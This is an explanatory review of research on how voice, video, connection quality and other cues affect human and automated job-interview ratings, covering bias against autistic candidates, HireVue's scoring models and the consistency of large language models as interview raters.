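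Thakur's own experiment suggests the opposite. Eighty people rated interviews for a job managing a school cafeteria. Their ratings correlated with job performance at 0.48 from video, 0.16 from audio and 0.04 from transcripts. This is weak evidence against text-only scoring because there were only three candidates, the best, the middle and the worst of 18 cafeteria managers. Three people can be ranked in only six orders, so an irrelevant trait such as neat hair has a one-in-six chance of matching their ranking at work exactly, no matter how many raters take part.

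The studies suggest that delivery may reveal a little about performance, at least for managers, and that most of what interviewers see duplicates what they hear. All of the studies are too small to support much more than that.

### Connections, cameras and the medium

The evidence that interviewers respond to irrelevant cues is stronger, because researchers can create such cues on purpose. Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018), in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, filmed four actors as applicants for a legal secretary's job. They made a second version of each video with frozen frames, poorer colour and background static, but viewers could still hear every word. The 97 people in the first experiment each saw two videos in good quality and two in poor quality, and rated how hirable each candidate was from 1 to 10. Candidates averaged 6.91 in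 the good-quality videos and 6.31 in the poor-quality ones.

A second group of 96 people first read that video quality can bias assessments and that they should try to prevent this. The averages were 6.91 and 6.35, so the warning made no noticeable difference. Across both experiments, 162 people gave their highest rating only to candidates with the same kind of connection, and for 64% of them it was a good connection. These viewers saw a short clip and no résumé, so the effect may be smaller when an employer knows more about the candidate.

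Gaze has a similar problem on video calls. The camera sits above the screen, so a candidate who looks at the interviewer's face appears to be looking down. In *Off-camera gaze decreases evaluation scores in a simulated online job interview* (Shinya, Yamane and colleagues, 2024), 12 Japanese students gave the same prepared speech twice, once looking at the camera and once at a face on the screen. Thirty-seven full-time workers rated both videos and a voice-only version. The students scored lower on every criterion, including hireability, when they looked at the face. When they looked at the camera, they scored no better than with voice alone, so being visible did not raise their scores in either case.

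The interview medium can affect ratings even when the connection works and the candidate looks in the right place. Melchers, Petrig and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Conventional and Technology-Mediated Selection Interviews*, ran simulated interviews in person, by telephone and by videoconference. Interviewees were equally anxious and strained in all three, but got lower ratings by phone and video than in person. They may have performed less well at a distance, or the interviewers may have judged them more harshly. The paper cites an earlier study that supports the second explanation, in which the same interviewees got higher ratings from people who met them than from people who watched a recording. Melchers and colleagues advise employers to use the same medium for all applicants to a job.

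These experiments also show that a cue can sway interviewers without being informative, contrary to a common defence of intuition. Fiechter and colleagues decided at random which videos to spoil, so connection quality was unrelated to the candidates' ability, but it still changed the ratings. The actors' voices in Schroeder and Epley's experiments raised ratings too, and so did a change of gaze by the same student giving the same speech.

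A bad connection can mean that a candidate lives in the countryside or can't afford a better one. A defender of the cue could argue that the laboratory cases are artificial and that in real interviews it often means the candidate didn't prepare, as Fiechter and colleagues think some viewers may have assumed. Finding out which matters more requires comparing the cue with later performance, not just measuring its effect on interviewers. At the publishing company DeGroot and Motowidlo studied, vocal and visual cues were almost equally related to interviewers' judgments (0.20 and 0.21), but vocal cues had a higher correlation with performance (0.20) than visual cues did (0.14).

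### Autistic candidates and other cultures

If interviewers read a flat voice as dullness and an averted gaze as evasiveness, people who normally speak flatly or avoid eye contact will be at a disadvantage whatever they say. Autism is the best-studied case. In *Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews*, Norris, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) showed videos of mock interviews to 90 people who didn't know that some candidates were autistic. The viewers judged the autistic candidates to be more monotonous in tone and less composed, with less natural eye contact and gestures.

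Several experiments have compared videos of job candidates with transcripts. In one, described in the University of Vermont's *Seeing is Disliking* (2023), Whelpley and May recorded 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic college students pitching themselves for their dream job. The 151 students who watched the videos were less willing to hire the autistic candidates, even though they considered them equally qualified. The 158 who read transcripts preferred the autistic candidates. The readers also rated them as more attractive without having seen them, which suggests that a single overall impression drove all the ratings.

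Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, found much the same outside job interviews. In a mock audition for a television show, observers formed less favourable impressions of autistic people from audio, silent video, video with sound and still images. *The role of interpersonal synchrony in forming impressions* reviews these results and notes that transcripts were the exception.

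In the second part of the study by Norris and colleagues, employers rated non-autistic candidates higher for confidence and communication skills on video than on paper, but autistic candidates got no such benefit. Video raised the ratings of non-autistic candidates rather than lowering those of autistic candidates, but either effect puts autistic candidates at a disadvantage.

However, transcripts don't always remove the gap in ratings between autistic and non-autistic candidates. Maras, Norris and colleagues (2020), in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, interviewed 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults with ordinary interview questions. Employment professionals who read the transcripts rated the autistic candidates' answers lower. More direct questions with prompts reduced the difference in answer quality, but the autistic candidates still scored lower on confidence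 and likeability.

The difference from Whelpley and May's result probably lies in the questions. Their students had time to prepare and clear instructions to describe their qualifications and explain why they would be strong candidates. An open question such as "tell me about yourself" leaves candidates to guess what the interviewer wants, and a wrong guess remains in the transcript. Removing the voice and face addresses bias in judging the answers, but doesn't make a badly asked question any clearer to the candidate.

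Telling the interviewer about an autism diagnosis may also help. *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews* used videos of 14 autistic candidates, and raters who knew of the diagnosis gave better ratings than raters who didn't. Disclosure helped where the warning about poor connections failed, perhaps because a diagnosis gives the rater a specific reason for an unusual manner. But it requires candidates to reveal a disability to a stranger who is deciding whether to hire them.

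There is less evidence on culture. Interviewers tend to take sustained eye contact as a sign of sincerity, conscientiousness and even intelligence, according to Martín-Raugh's summary for SPSP. That disadvantages people who grew up looking away out of politeness. Sharing a culture with the evaluator evidently doesn't always help, though. In the experiment by Shinya and colleagues, evaluators marked down averted gaze when rating Japanese students in Japan, where norms about eye contact differ from those in the West. The effect of accents is clearer. Fiechter and colleagues cite two studies in which candidates with foreign or Hispanic accents got lower ratings. A transcript hides the accent, provided the speech recognition transcribes the words correctly.

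### When delivery is part of the job

Delivery is part of the job when an employee's results depend on how other people react to it. A salesperson has to earn a stranger's trust, and a call-centre agent has to calm an angry customer by voice alone. For both, winning the liking and trust that DeGroot and Motowidlo identified is much of the job. A web designer who deals with colleagues mostly in writing has much less use for a warm voice. Managers fall somewhere in between. The studies of performance above mostly concern managers, so their results may not apply to sales and call-centre work or to jobs like web design.

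Rating delivery as well as content can make an interview score better or worse at predicting job performance. Suppose ratings of content alone correlate with performance at 0.30, and an interviewer adds an equally weighted rating of delivery that is unrelated to content. If delivery is also unrelated to performance, the total score's correlation with performance drops to 0.30 ÷ √2, or about 0.21. If delivery correlates with performance at 0.20, the total's correlation rises to (0.30 + 0.20) ÷ √2, or about 0.35. Adding delivery improves the score only if delivery's own correlation with performance is above about 0.12.

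The break-even point falls to 0.07 if delivery gets only half as much weight as content. It rises to 0.18 if the weights stay equal but good talkers also tend to give better answers, so that the two ratings correlate at 0.3. DeGroot and Motowidlo's estimates of 0.14 to 0.20 are close enough to these values, and uncertain enough, that an employer can't assume delivery will help without evidence from the job in question.

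The same cue can be useful for one job and noise for another:

| Cue | Likely to matter when | Likely to be noise when |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-paced speech | People rely on spoken instructions, as in a call centre | The work is mostly written |
| Warm, varied intonation | The employee has to win people over by voice, as in sales | The job turns on analysis or craft |
| Eye contact | The employee serves customers in person | The interview is on video, or the job is by phone |
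| Long hesitations | The job demands quick spoken answers | The candidate is nervous about being interviewed |
| Sharp picture and sound | Almost never | The candidate has a slow connection |

An interviewer can correctly read slow speech as a sign of nerves and still misjudge how well the candidate would do the job. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Sound of Employability* describes research by Feiler and Powell in which candidates who spoke more slowly reported feeling more nervous, and recruiters perceived them as more nervous. But a nurse who dreads interviews may be calm on a ward, and the interviewer is meant to rate how well the nurse would work there.

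Even where delivery matters, an overall impression measures it poorly. Martín-Raugh recommends more detailed rubrics to make interviewers think harder, though her meta-analysis found that structuring interviews did little to weaken the effect of nonverbal cues. A call centre could go further and score problem solving and delivery separately. One assessor could read the transcript and rate the candidate's problem solving, while another listens to the candidate handle a mock complaint and rates only whether a customer would understand the explanation and feel reassured. A pleasant voice could then raise the delivery score without also raising the score for problem solving.

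## Do machines judge better when they are also given voice and video?

People rate the same answer differently when they can hear or see the candidate. With software, researchers can more precisely test what each cue contributes, because they control what a model receives. They can train separate models on the words, the voice and the face, and compare these with a model trained on all three.

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, tested this with mock interviews for a team leader's job. The 733 participants, mostly university students, each recorded answers to six questions. At least three trained research assistants watched each interview and rated whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether the person would do the job well. The models predicted the average of these ratings, called "hireability".

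The models worked from measurements, about 5,650 of which described the words, mostly by counting particular words and phrases. Another 125 described the voice, including its loudness and quality, and 250 described facial movements, the size of the face in the picture and body movement. To study gender gaps, Booth and colleagues selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical average ratings. They trained and tested each model 100 times on different splits of these 524 people.

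| What the model received | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation for women minus correlation for men | Lower selection rate ÷ higher | How well the input reveals gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Face and body | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| All of these | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The selection rates assume that an employer takes the top-scoring tenth of candidates. The last column gives the chance that a model trained to recognise gender would correctly tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

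Adding voice and video to the words raised the correlation with human ratings by only 0.01. Words alone reached 0.45 and voice alone reached 0.35, so if the two were unrelated, together they would reach about 0.57. Either the voice carried mostly the same information as the words, or the model combined them badly. The latter is a real possibility because Booth and colleagues put all the measurements into a single pool, where 94% of them described words.

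The gender gaps are less certain than they look. The selection ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so even a fair process rarely gives exactly 1. If an employer chose 52 of these 524 people by lottery, the ratio would average about 0.82 and would fall below four-fifths nearly half the time. The words-only ratio of 0.87 is therefore as even as a fair process could be expected to produce, and the 0.76 for all channels could easily be chance. The 0.52 for face and body is harder to attribute to chance, since a lottery would give a ratio that low only about 3% of the time. Running the models 100 times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run used the same people.

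The differences in accuracy are also uncertain. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap of 0.09 between the two correlations, in either direction, about one time in five. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier study by Muralidhar and colleagues in which the model was more accurate for men. The evidence that a voice reveals gender almost perfectly is much stronger.

### How an extra channel can widen a gap

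A companion study offers stronger evidence that models can enlarge a gap in human ratings. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, trained models on words, voice and video from 511 students. The hireability gap between men and women was 0.11 standard deviations in the human ratings and 0.37 in the model's scores. The selection ratio fell from 1.0 to 0.70. The gap also grew for the other qualities the models scored, which were five personality traits and perceived intelligence.

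The hireability scores correlated with the human ratings almost equally well for women (0.43) and men (0.44). An auditor who compared only the model's accuracy for each group would have missed the wider gap.

Part of the increase may be simple arithmetic. Scores from a well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.43 have only about 0.43 times the spread of the ratings. If the inputs reveal gender, the model can learn the average difference between men and women and reproduce all of it. A gap of 0.11 standard deviations in the ratings then becomes 0.11 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.26 standard deviations, in the model's scores. The averages are no further apart, but the gap is larger relative to the differences between individuals, and an employer who takes only the top scorers will notice it.

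Adding voice or video can also introduce a gap between groups that is absent from the word scores. Suppose men and women score equally on words but differ by 0.5 standard deviations on voice, perhaps because the model gives louder speakers higher scores. If the two scores are uncorrelated and words count twice as much as voice, the gap in the total is 0.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.22 standard deviations. With a pass mark that admits a tenth of the higher-scoring group, the other group would pass at about 0.66 times that rate. Psychologists call it contamination when a score varies with something other than the quality it is supposed to measure.

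The companion study had no words-only model, so it can't show how much of the wider gap came from voice and video. Words can contribute too, since they reveal something about gender.

In the main study, Booth and colleagues removed the measurements that revealed gender, ten at a time, until a model could no longer guess it. This eliminated about a third of the word measurements, all but about eight of the 125 vocal ones and every visual one, so the all-channel model then relied almost entirely on words. Its correlation with the ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.38, and it was equally accurate for men and women. A model using only the remaining word measurements correlated with the ratings at 0.36.

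### Personality and newer models

How much words, voice and video each help depends on what the raters are judging. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) trained models on three sets of mock interviews, 1,073 in all, to predict five personality traits. The models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.40 with interviewers' ratings, but only about 0.12 with participants' self-reports.

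The models were best at predicting how extraverted interviewers thought someone was, with a correlation of 0.65. This was also the only trait for which voice got more weight than words:

| Trait | Words | Voice | Face and head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Conscientiousness | 54% | 36% | 9% |
| Agreeableness | 87% | Small | Small |
| Emotional stability | 80% | Small | Small |
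| Openness | 87% | Small | Small |

The models scored people as more extraverted if they talked more, louder and faster, and if their smiles varied more. They scored people as more conscientious if they gave longer answers and used longer words, and as more agreeable if they mentioned help. These patterns make sense, but the percentages are only a rough guide to how useful each channel is. In the extraversion models, the share for words ranged from 17.5% to 60% across the three sets of interviews, and Hickman and colleagues didn't report how accurate each channel was by itself.

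The evidence for video is stronger in newer models. *RecruitView* (2025), a project that built a dataset and a model for predicting personality and interview performance, also tested each channel separately. Predictions from video alone had a correlation of 0.45 with the target ratings, compared with 0.42 for text and 0.38 for audio. Simply joining the channels, instead of using the project's more elaborate method, reduced performance by 21.8%. This supports the suspicion that Booth and colleagues' pooled model understated what voice and video could add.

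Video probably did so much better here than in the earlier study because newer models use more of the image. Booth and colleagues measured facial and body movement, whereas a general video model can also detect clothes, lighting and the room behind the candidate. Human raters respond to some of these details too, so a model that detects them will agree with the raters more often, whether or not the details are relevant to the job.

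*EMMR* (2026) describes a multimodal large language model that rates personality from video, audio and a transcript. Removing the video raised its average squared error by 44% on both test datasets. Removing the audio raised the error by 80% on one and 97% on the other, and removing the transcript also made the ratings substantially less accurate. The model therefore relies on all three inputs. But a system designed to use sound can do badly without it, even if a system designed for text alone would do nearly as well as one with sound.

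A competition win can show that a multimodal system beats its rivals, but it doesn't isolate what the video or audio contributed. The winning entry in the AVI Challenge 2025, a contest in automated interview assessment, combined video, audio and text from six answers per candidate. *Listening to the Unspoken* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average squared error of 0.1824 for this entry, or a typical miss of about 0.43 points on the rating scale.

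A more practical benefit may be that people can check the evidence. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out timestamped moments in the words, voice and video and calculates its scores from them. The system ranked candidates more accurately than other multimodal models on the *RecruitView* data and on a private set of hospitality interviews. A recruiter could replay a moment the system flagged and disagree with it, which is harder to do with a score alone.

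High accuracy on these datasets can also come from shortcuts. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2026) warns that the target scores may be correlated with candidates' backgrounds. A model could then predict the scores by recognising the background and ignoring the answer. To check for this, the researchers compared their models with a simple one that used only facts about the candidate. If the simple model did about as well, the video and audio results would be weak evidence that the models had measured ability.

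### Agreeing with raters or predicting work

Like the tests of HireVue's text models, most of these comparisons measure agreement with human raters, so they show which inputs help a machine imitate people who watched a video. If raters mark candidates down for a poor connection, as viewers did in the experiment by Fiechter and colleagues, a model given the video can learn to do the same. This will improve its agreement with the raters but may make it worse at choosing employees.

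This limitation makes the result from Booth and colleagues more striking. Their raters could hear and see the candidates, which should have favoured models with voice and video, but the gain was tiny. The limitation also weakens the case for video in *RecruitView*, because better agreement with the ratings may come from reproducing the raters' irrelevant reactions.

Few studies use measures other than ratings. Hickman and colleagues compared their models' scores with students' grades and test results. When they applied a model to a different set of interviews from the one it was trained on, its extraversion scores correlated with high-school grades at up to 0.22. But the models used words, voice and video together, so the result doesn't show whether voice or video helped. According to a summary by SIOP, the main US society for industrial psychologists, the study didn't measure job performance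 or test for bias.

HireVue had data closer to what an employer needs, because it trained its earlier models on how existing employees performed. The company compared versions with and without nonverbal data. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. If a model's correlation with performance were 0.30, a 4% improvement would raise it to about 0.31, and a 0.25% improvement would be too small to notice.

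These are a company's own figures, given while explaining why it had dropped a product feature. But they fit the evidence on human interviewers, since delivery should matter most in jobs that depend on how customers react.

### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue's video platform at first only hosted interviews. The company later added optional software that scored them using the candidate's words, voice and facial movements, such as smiling or furrowing the brow. The software compared candidates with people already doing the job. By 2021, according to Kahn, about 20% of HireVue's customers used the scoring, and the rest had people review the videos.

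In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US non-profit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In the complaint, *In re HireVue*, EPIC argued that the company used secret, unproven algorithms to judge qualities such as "emotional intelligence", and that candidates had no meaningful way to challenge the results. It also accused HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition.

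The dispute over facial recognition was partly about definitions. HireVue said that it used "expression recognition" to study facial movements and never used faces to identify people. EPIC used the Federal Trade Commission's broader definition, which includes software that analyses a face to predict emotions. HireVue's distinction would do little to reassure a candidate worried about being rejected for a blank expression.

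EPIC and HireVue also gave very different impressions of how much facial expressions mattered. EPIC, attributing the figure to HireVue, said they determined 10% to 30% of a score. HireVue said they were a very small percentage of the characteristics its software reviewed. Both could be true, because a few characteristics can carry a lot of weight. The 10% to 30% could also be consistent with Zuloaga's later 0.25%. She told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely", so expressions could carry considerable weight in a score while adding almost no new information. Candidates whose faces didn't match their words would then gain or lose points, even though including expressions barely improved the predictions.

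HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped visual analysis the year before. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, gave improved language analysis as the reason. The company's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Wired that facial analysis added some value for customers but "it wasn't worth the concern" (*Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, 2021). The two explanations are compatible, since HireVue had little reason to defend a feature that added little.

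HireVue's system did not become text-only as soon as it stopped analyzing faces. Wired reported that it still used intonation, and Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors that the company was reviewing for bias. Liff and colleagues later cited larger differences between groups, reported by Booth and colleagues, as a reason for using only text. Those differences are a reasonable basis for caution, but the gender figures are too uncertain to count as proof.

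### Can a face or voice reveal emotion?

Software that analyses faces may detect that the corners of a candidate's mouth rose, label this as happiness, infer that the candidate is friendly and predict success with customers. The measurement of the mouth may be accurate even if every later step is wrong.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who studies emotion, told Wired that a face alone doesn't reveal someone's emotion or character. People smile when they are pleased, but also when they are nervous or being polite. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, told SHRM that expressions vary with culture, context and disability, and that candidates can fake them.

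Software's readings of a candidate's face and voice can change from one interview to the next. Grajeda, Cordova and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations*, recorded 54 students before and after three practice sessions with a chatbot. The share of time that software classified their facial expressions as positive rose from 3.5% to 14.8%, and the share it classified as vocal happiness rose from 2.8% to 10.7%. The study had no control group, so the increases may have come from the practice or simply from knowing what to expect the second time. Either way, the students' characters probably didn't change, and an employer who scored their "positivity" would have been rewarding familiarity with interviews.

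One response is to give models raw measurements of facial muscles instead of named emotions. Hickman and colleagues did this partly because candidates may feel pressure to look calm when they are stressed. But people can still bring in emotion names when they interpret the results. The models gave lower scores for emotional stability when a stretched lip coincided with parted lips, and the researchers explained this by noting that a stretched lip is associated with fear.

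Nonverbal measurement is easier to defend when it makes no claims about feelings. Grajeda and colleagues say that readings of pace, pitch and expression can describe behaviour but shouldn't serve as direct measures of confidence or emotional stability. This distinction matters in Europe, where the law restricts emotion inference at work. If a call-centre agent speaks too fast for customers to follow, that is a problem whether the agent is anxious, excited or always talks that way. An employer can test whether the speech is too fast by asking listeners to repeat the instructions they heard.

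The same defence could apply to smiling. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs, and an employer can use such a correlation without knowing what the employee felt. But the employer needs evidence from the job in question, and the scores could still penalise people who smile less or speak differently for reasons unrelated to their work. Zuloaga acknowledged to Wired that it was hard to know whether something like a stutter affected HireVue's scores. Measuring pace accurately would put such candidates at a greater disadvantage if the employer had no good reason to care about pace.

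Hickok criticised the analysis of words as well as faces and voices, telling SHRM that there was no credible causal link between workplace success and intonation, word choice or word complexity. If she is right about word choice, removing the audio and video doesn't make the score valid. A system that infers "composure" from a transcript is inferring a hidden quality from behaviour, and its developer still has to show that the quality is there.

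## Are transcript scores consistent, and do they measure what they claim?

A transcript score meant to measure "composure" should be reliable, predict job performance, agree with trained raters' scores for the same answer, and differ from scores for other qualities. Liff and colleagues ran all of these checks on HireVue's text-only models, which cover 15 competencies. They knew of no earlier work that had compared automated interview scores with employers' own performance data.

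| Comparison | Average correlation | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and human ratings of the same competency | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.74 | About 2,400 answers per competency |
| Same competency on two occasions | 0.72 | Highest for communication, 0.82 | 181,745 pairs of answers |
| Software scores for different competencies | 0.58 | 0.48 (team orientation) to 0.74 (communication) | 48,252 assessments in 34 employer samples |
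| Overall score and job performance | 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.27 | 1,124 people in five employer samples |

### Agreement with raters and between attempts

The software agreed with the human panel's average ratings about as well as a second panel of the same size would have, even though it had only the words. Its correlation with those averages was 0.66, and the averages themselves had a reliability of 0.66. Because the ratings are noisy, even a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of only √0.66, or about 0.81.

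The result doesn't seem limited to HireVue. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* describes language models that scored spoken answers from 3,174 recent hires at a large technology company. The models' scores for interpersonal and decision-making skills correlated with human scores at 0.66 to 0.74. Such software can evidently stand in for trained raters, though these correlations don't measure how good the raters' judgments are.

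The 0.72 depends more on the candidates than on the software. A regression with fixed weights gives the same transcript the same score every time, so the scores varied because of what people said on the two occasions and how accurately the speech recognition transcribed it. These were real applicants who had tried again after a rejection or applied for another job, on average 44 days later. Some had probably improved or told a different story the second time.

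Human-scored interviews look much less stable. Liff and colleagues cite correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 for interviews a year apart, although people change more in a year than in six weeks. Still, even with a correlation of 0.72, a candidate who scores in the top tenth on one competency has only about a 48% chance of doing so again. Averaging several answers makes scores more stable, which is why communication, scored on every question, reached 0.82. But stability is weak evidence that a score measures the right thing, since a person's word choice also changes little in six weeks.

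### Are the competencies really separate?

Employers choose competencies to suit the job, perhaps composure for a call centre or attention to safety for a factory. The choice matters only if the scores for those competencies differ. But scores for different competencies correlate at 0.58 on average, not far below the 0.66 correlation between the software's and people's ratings of the same competency.

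The true overlap may be larger, because random variation in the scores lowers the correlations between them. Dividing 0.58 by the retest reliability of 0.72 to correct for this gives an estimate of about 0.81. That may be too high, since answers probably vary more over six weeks than within one interview.

Some overlap is legitimate, since a well-organised person may be both dependable and driven to get results. But some of it probably comes from how HireVue built the models. Models for different competencies share many of the same word measurements. Before using RoBERTa to score any competency, HireVue's developers also trained it to predict the raters' communication scores, so the 768 numbers it produces reflect that training even when the software is scoring safety or composure. The software's communication scores correlated more strongly with its scores for other competencies than with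 human ratings of communication.

*The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* tested for this kind of general impression with a neutral question, which targeted none of the competencies being assessed. A large language model scored written answers from 117 people to questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. The competency scores correlated substantially with each other and with the neutral-question score. After the researchers statistically removed the neutral-question score, collaboration and critical thinking became distinct, but communication and leadership still overlapped. An employer that uses the raw scores therefore gets a general impression mixed with some information about specific competencies.

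Human interviewers have the same difficulty. In a 2004 study by van Iddekinge and colleagues, which Liff and colleagues cite, ratings of different qualities correlated more strongly with each other than ratings of the same quality from two interviews did. HireVue's models compare well with human interviewers on this measure, but that is a low standard.

The overlap is most harmful when a recruiter reads the scores as a profile of strengths and weaknesses. For example, a candidate may score higher on teamwork than on problem solving. If each score has a reliability of 0.72 and the two correlate at 0.58, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.72 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.33. A second interview would then reverse the order of the two scores about 39% of the time. The overall score is much more reliable, so an employer has better grounds for using it than for telling a candidate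 to work on problem solving.

### Do the scores predict job performance?

With 1,124 people, the correlation of 0.24 has a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.29, so the link between candidates' words and their later job performance is very unlikely to be due to chance. Results were also similar across the five employer samples, even though their performance measures differed.

At a healthcare company's call centre, 259 agents answered four questions, and the researchers compared their scores with customers' ratings in a short satisfaction survey. At a large manufacturer, applicants for maintenance jobs answered a single question about safety. After three months, supervisors used a three-point scale, from "not meeting expectations" to "exceeding expectations", to rate the applicants who were hired. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.20, even with only one answer and such a coarse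 measure of performance.

The software scored only transcripts, so a pleasant voice couldn't raise these people's scores directly. That removes one doubt raised by the older studies of vocal cues, in which interviewers and supervisors may simply have liked the same people. But articulate people could still get higher ratings from both the software and their supervisors without doing better work.

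As a benchmark, Liff and colleagues take an uncorrected 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people, from the review by Sackett and colleagues. HireVue's models did somewhat worse than that, but the benchmark comes from 105 results for other jobs and other interviews. Nobody independently rated the interviews in the five employer samples, so the study can't show whether people would have predicted these workers' performance better. (The hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues does compare software with recruiters, using applicants' later careers.)

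The same study found small group differences, as expected, because the training penalised them. No gap by gender or race exceeded 0.20 standard deviations in the four employer samples with demographic data. In the training data, the largest gap by gender, race or age was 0.14, but the researchers had to guess each person's group by running software on a still from the video. The software was right about race 87% of the time, and putting people in the wrong group tends to make a gap look smaller than it is.

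HireVue has an interest in all these results. The interviews are proprietary, and Liff and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the company had other validation studies with weaker results. Even so, 0.24 is believable because it is modest, was reported without the corrections that would have raised it, and applies to models that score only words.

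### How consistent are large language models?

A large language model can rate the same transcript differently on two occasions, which a regression with fixed weights can't. In July 2026, *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* tested this with nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The models rated ten sample answers to common behavioural questions, taken from a popular interview-preparation page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The prompt named a company and a seniority level and asked for one of five ratings, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", but included no rubric. The researchers repeated each rating 10 to 50 times, with the randomness setting at its lowest.

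| Rating | Share of the 4,600 ratings |
|---|---|
| No Hire | 0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.4% |

The scores may bunch into about two categories partly because of the answers used. All ten were published as examples for job seekers to learn from, so a competent scorer should seldom choose "No Hire" and might reasonably put most of them close together. The audit had no human ratings to show how far apart the answers really are. A proper test would include human ratings and some bad answers.

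The audit measured repeat consistency as the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. This share ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro, and was below 0.50 for four models.

A model can get a low figure even when its ratings are consistent. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.34, but its average rating barely changed from one question to the next, so there was very little difference between answers to measure. A model that rated every answer "Leaning Hire" 95% of the time, with random exceptions, would score about zero even though it almost always repeated its ratings, which would be useless for telling answers apart.

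When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash rated the same answer repeatedly, their ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. That is the spread that would result if about one rating in five were a grade away from the rest. This variation could easily decide the outcome for a candidate near the pass mark.

Software can reduce this kind of inconsistency cheaply by rating each answer many times and averaging the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 runs would raise a reliability of 0.16 to about 0.75. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that the model makes every time. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible example, in which language models consistently scored Indian job seekers' transcripts lower than British ones.

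Models also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about tough feedback and conflict "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated both "Leaning Hire". An employer that switched between them halfway through a hiring round would in effect change the pass mark, and candidates would have no way of knowing.

The audit's evidence on rankings is weaker. GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.4-pro's rankings of the answers correlated at only 0.25, while those of one pair of models from different companies correlated at 0.87. But with ten answers, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.76, which is too wide to support the paper's suggestion that upgrading within a brand can be worse than changing vendor.

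The audit also reports that identical answers received ratings two grades apart depending on the type of question, but its design can't show this because each question had its own answer. Most models gave the answer to "Tell me about yourself" a 2, and Gemini Flash gave the answer to "How do you handle not knowing the answer?" a 4, perhaps because the second answer was better. To test the effect of the question, the researchers would have had to pair the same answer with different questions. None of the ten answers averaged as high as "Hire", but without human ratings we can't tell whether the models were harsh or the popular advice was mediocre.

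Language models do better when researchers define what to look for. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared two models with 2,400 human judgments of 100 excerpts from research interviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.74 against the median human judgment and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.68. Two variations of the prompt lowered agreement only slightly, to 0.71 and 0.67. Research interviews are an easier case than job interviews in one respect, because participants have less reason to make themselves look good.

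Earlier models had more trouble. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated interviews. They found that the models could match or beat specially trained ones at judging personality, but that their reliability was low and their performance uneven. Researchers have since studied how the choice of model and prompt affects interview scores. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, cites a 2026 paper on this by Stockdale, Hickman and Liu.

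There is much less evidence that prompted models predict anything about work than there is for HireVue's regressions. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* used a chatbot to ask people about their past behaviour. It found "some support" that language-model scores predict work-related outcomes better than self-reported personality alone. It also found that short answers with little context made the scoring less accurate, so a poor score may mean only that the chatbot elicited too little information from the candidate.

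### Missing evidence and evidence of weakness

A brief answer can leave a competency unproven without showing that the candidate lacks it. Alsayed built an experiment around this distinction, with a system that could advance or decline to advance a candidate, or defer the decision until it had more evidence.

Suppose an employer scores the web designer's answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria: finding out what the client needed, revising the plan and keeping colleagues informed. The answer covers the first two well but doesn't mention telling colleagues, so a scorer might give 4, 4 and 1, for an average of 3. If the designer had added, "I didn't tell the developers until launch day," the scores could be the same, but the 1 would now reflect a known mistake rather than missing information.

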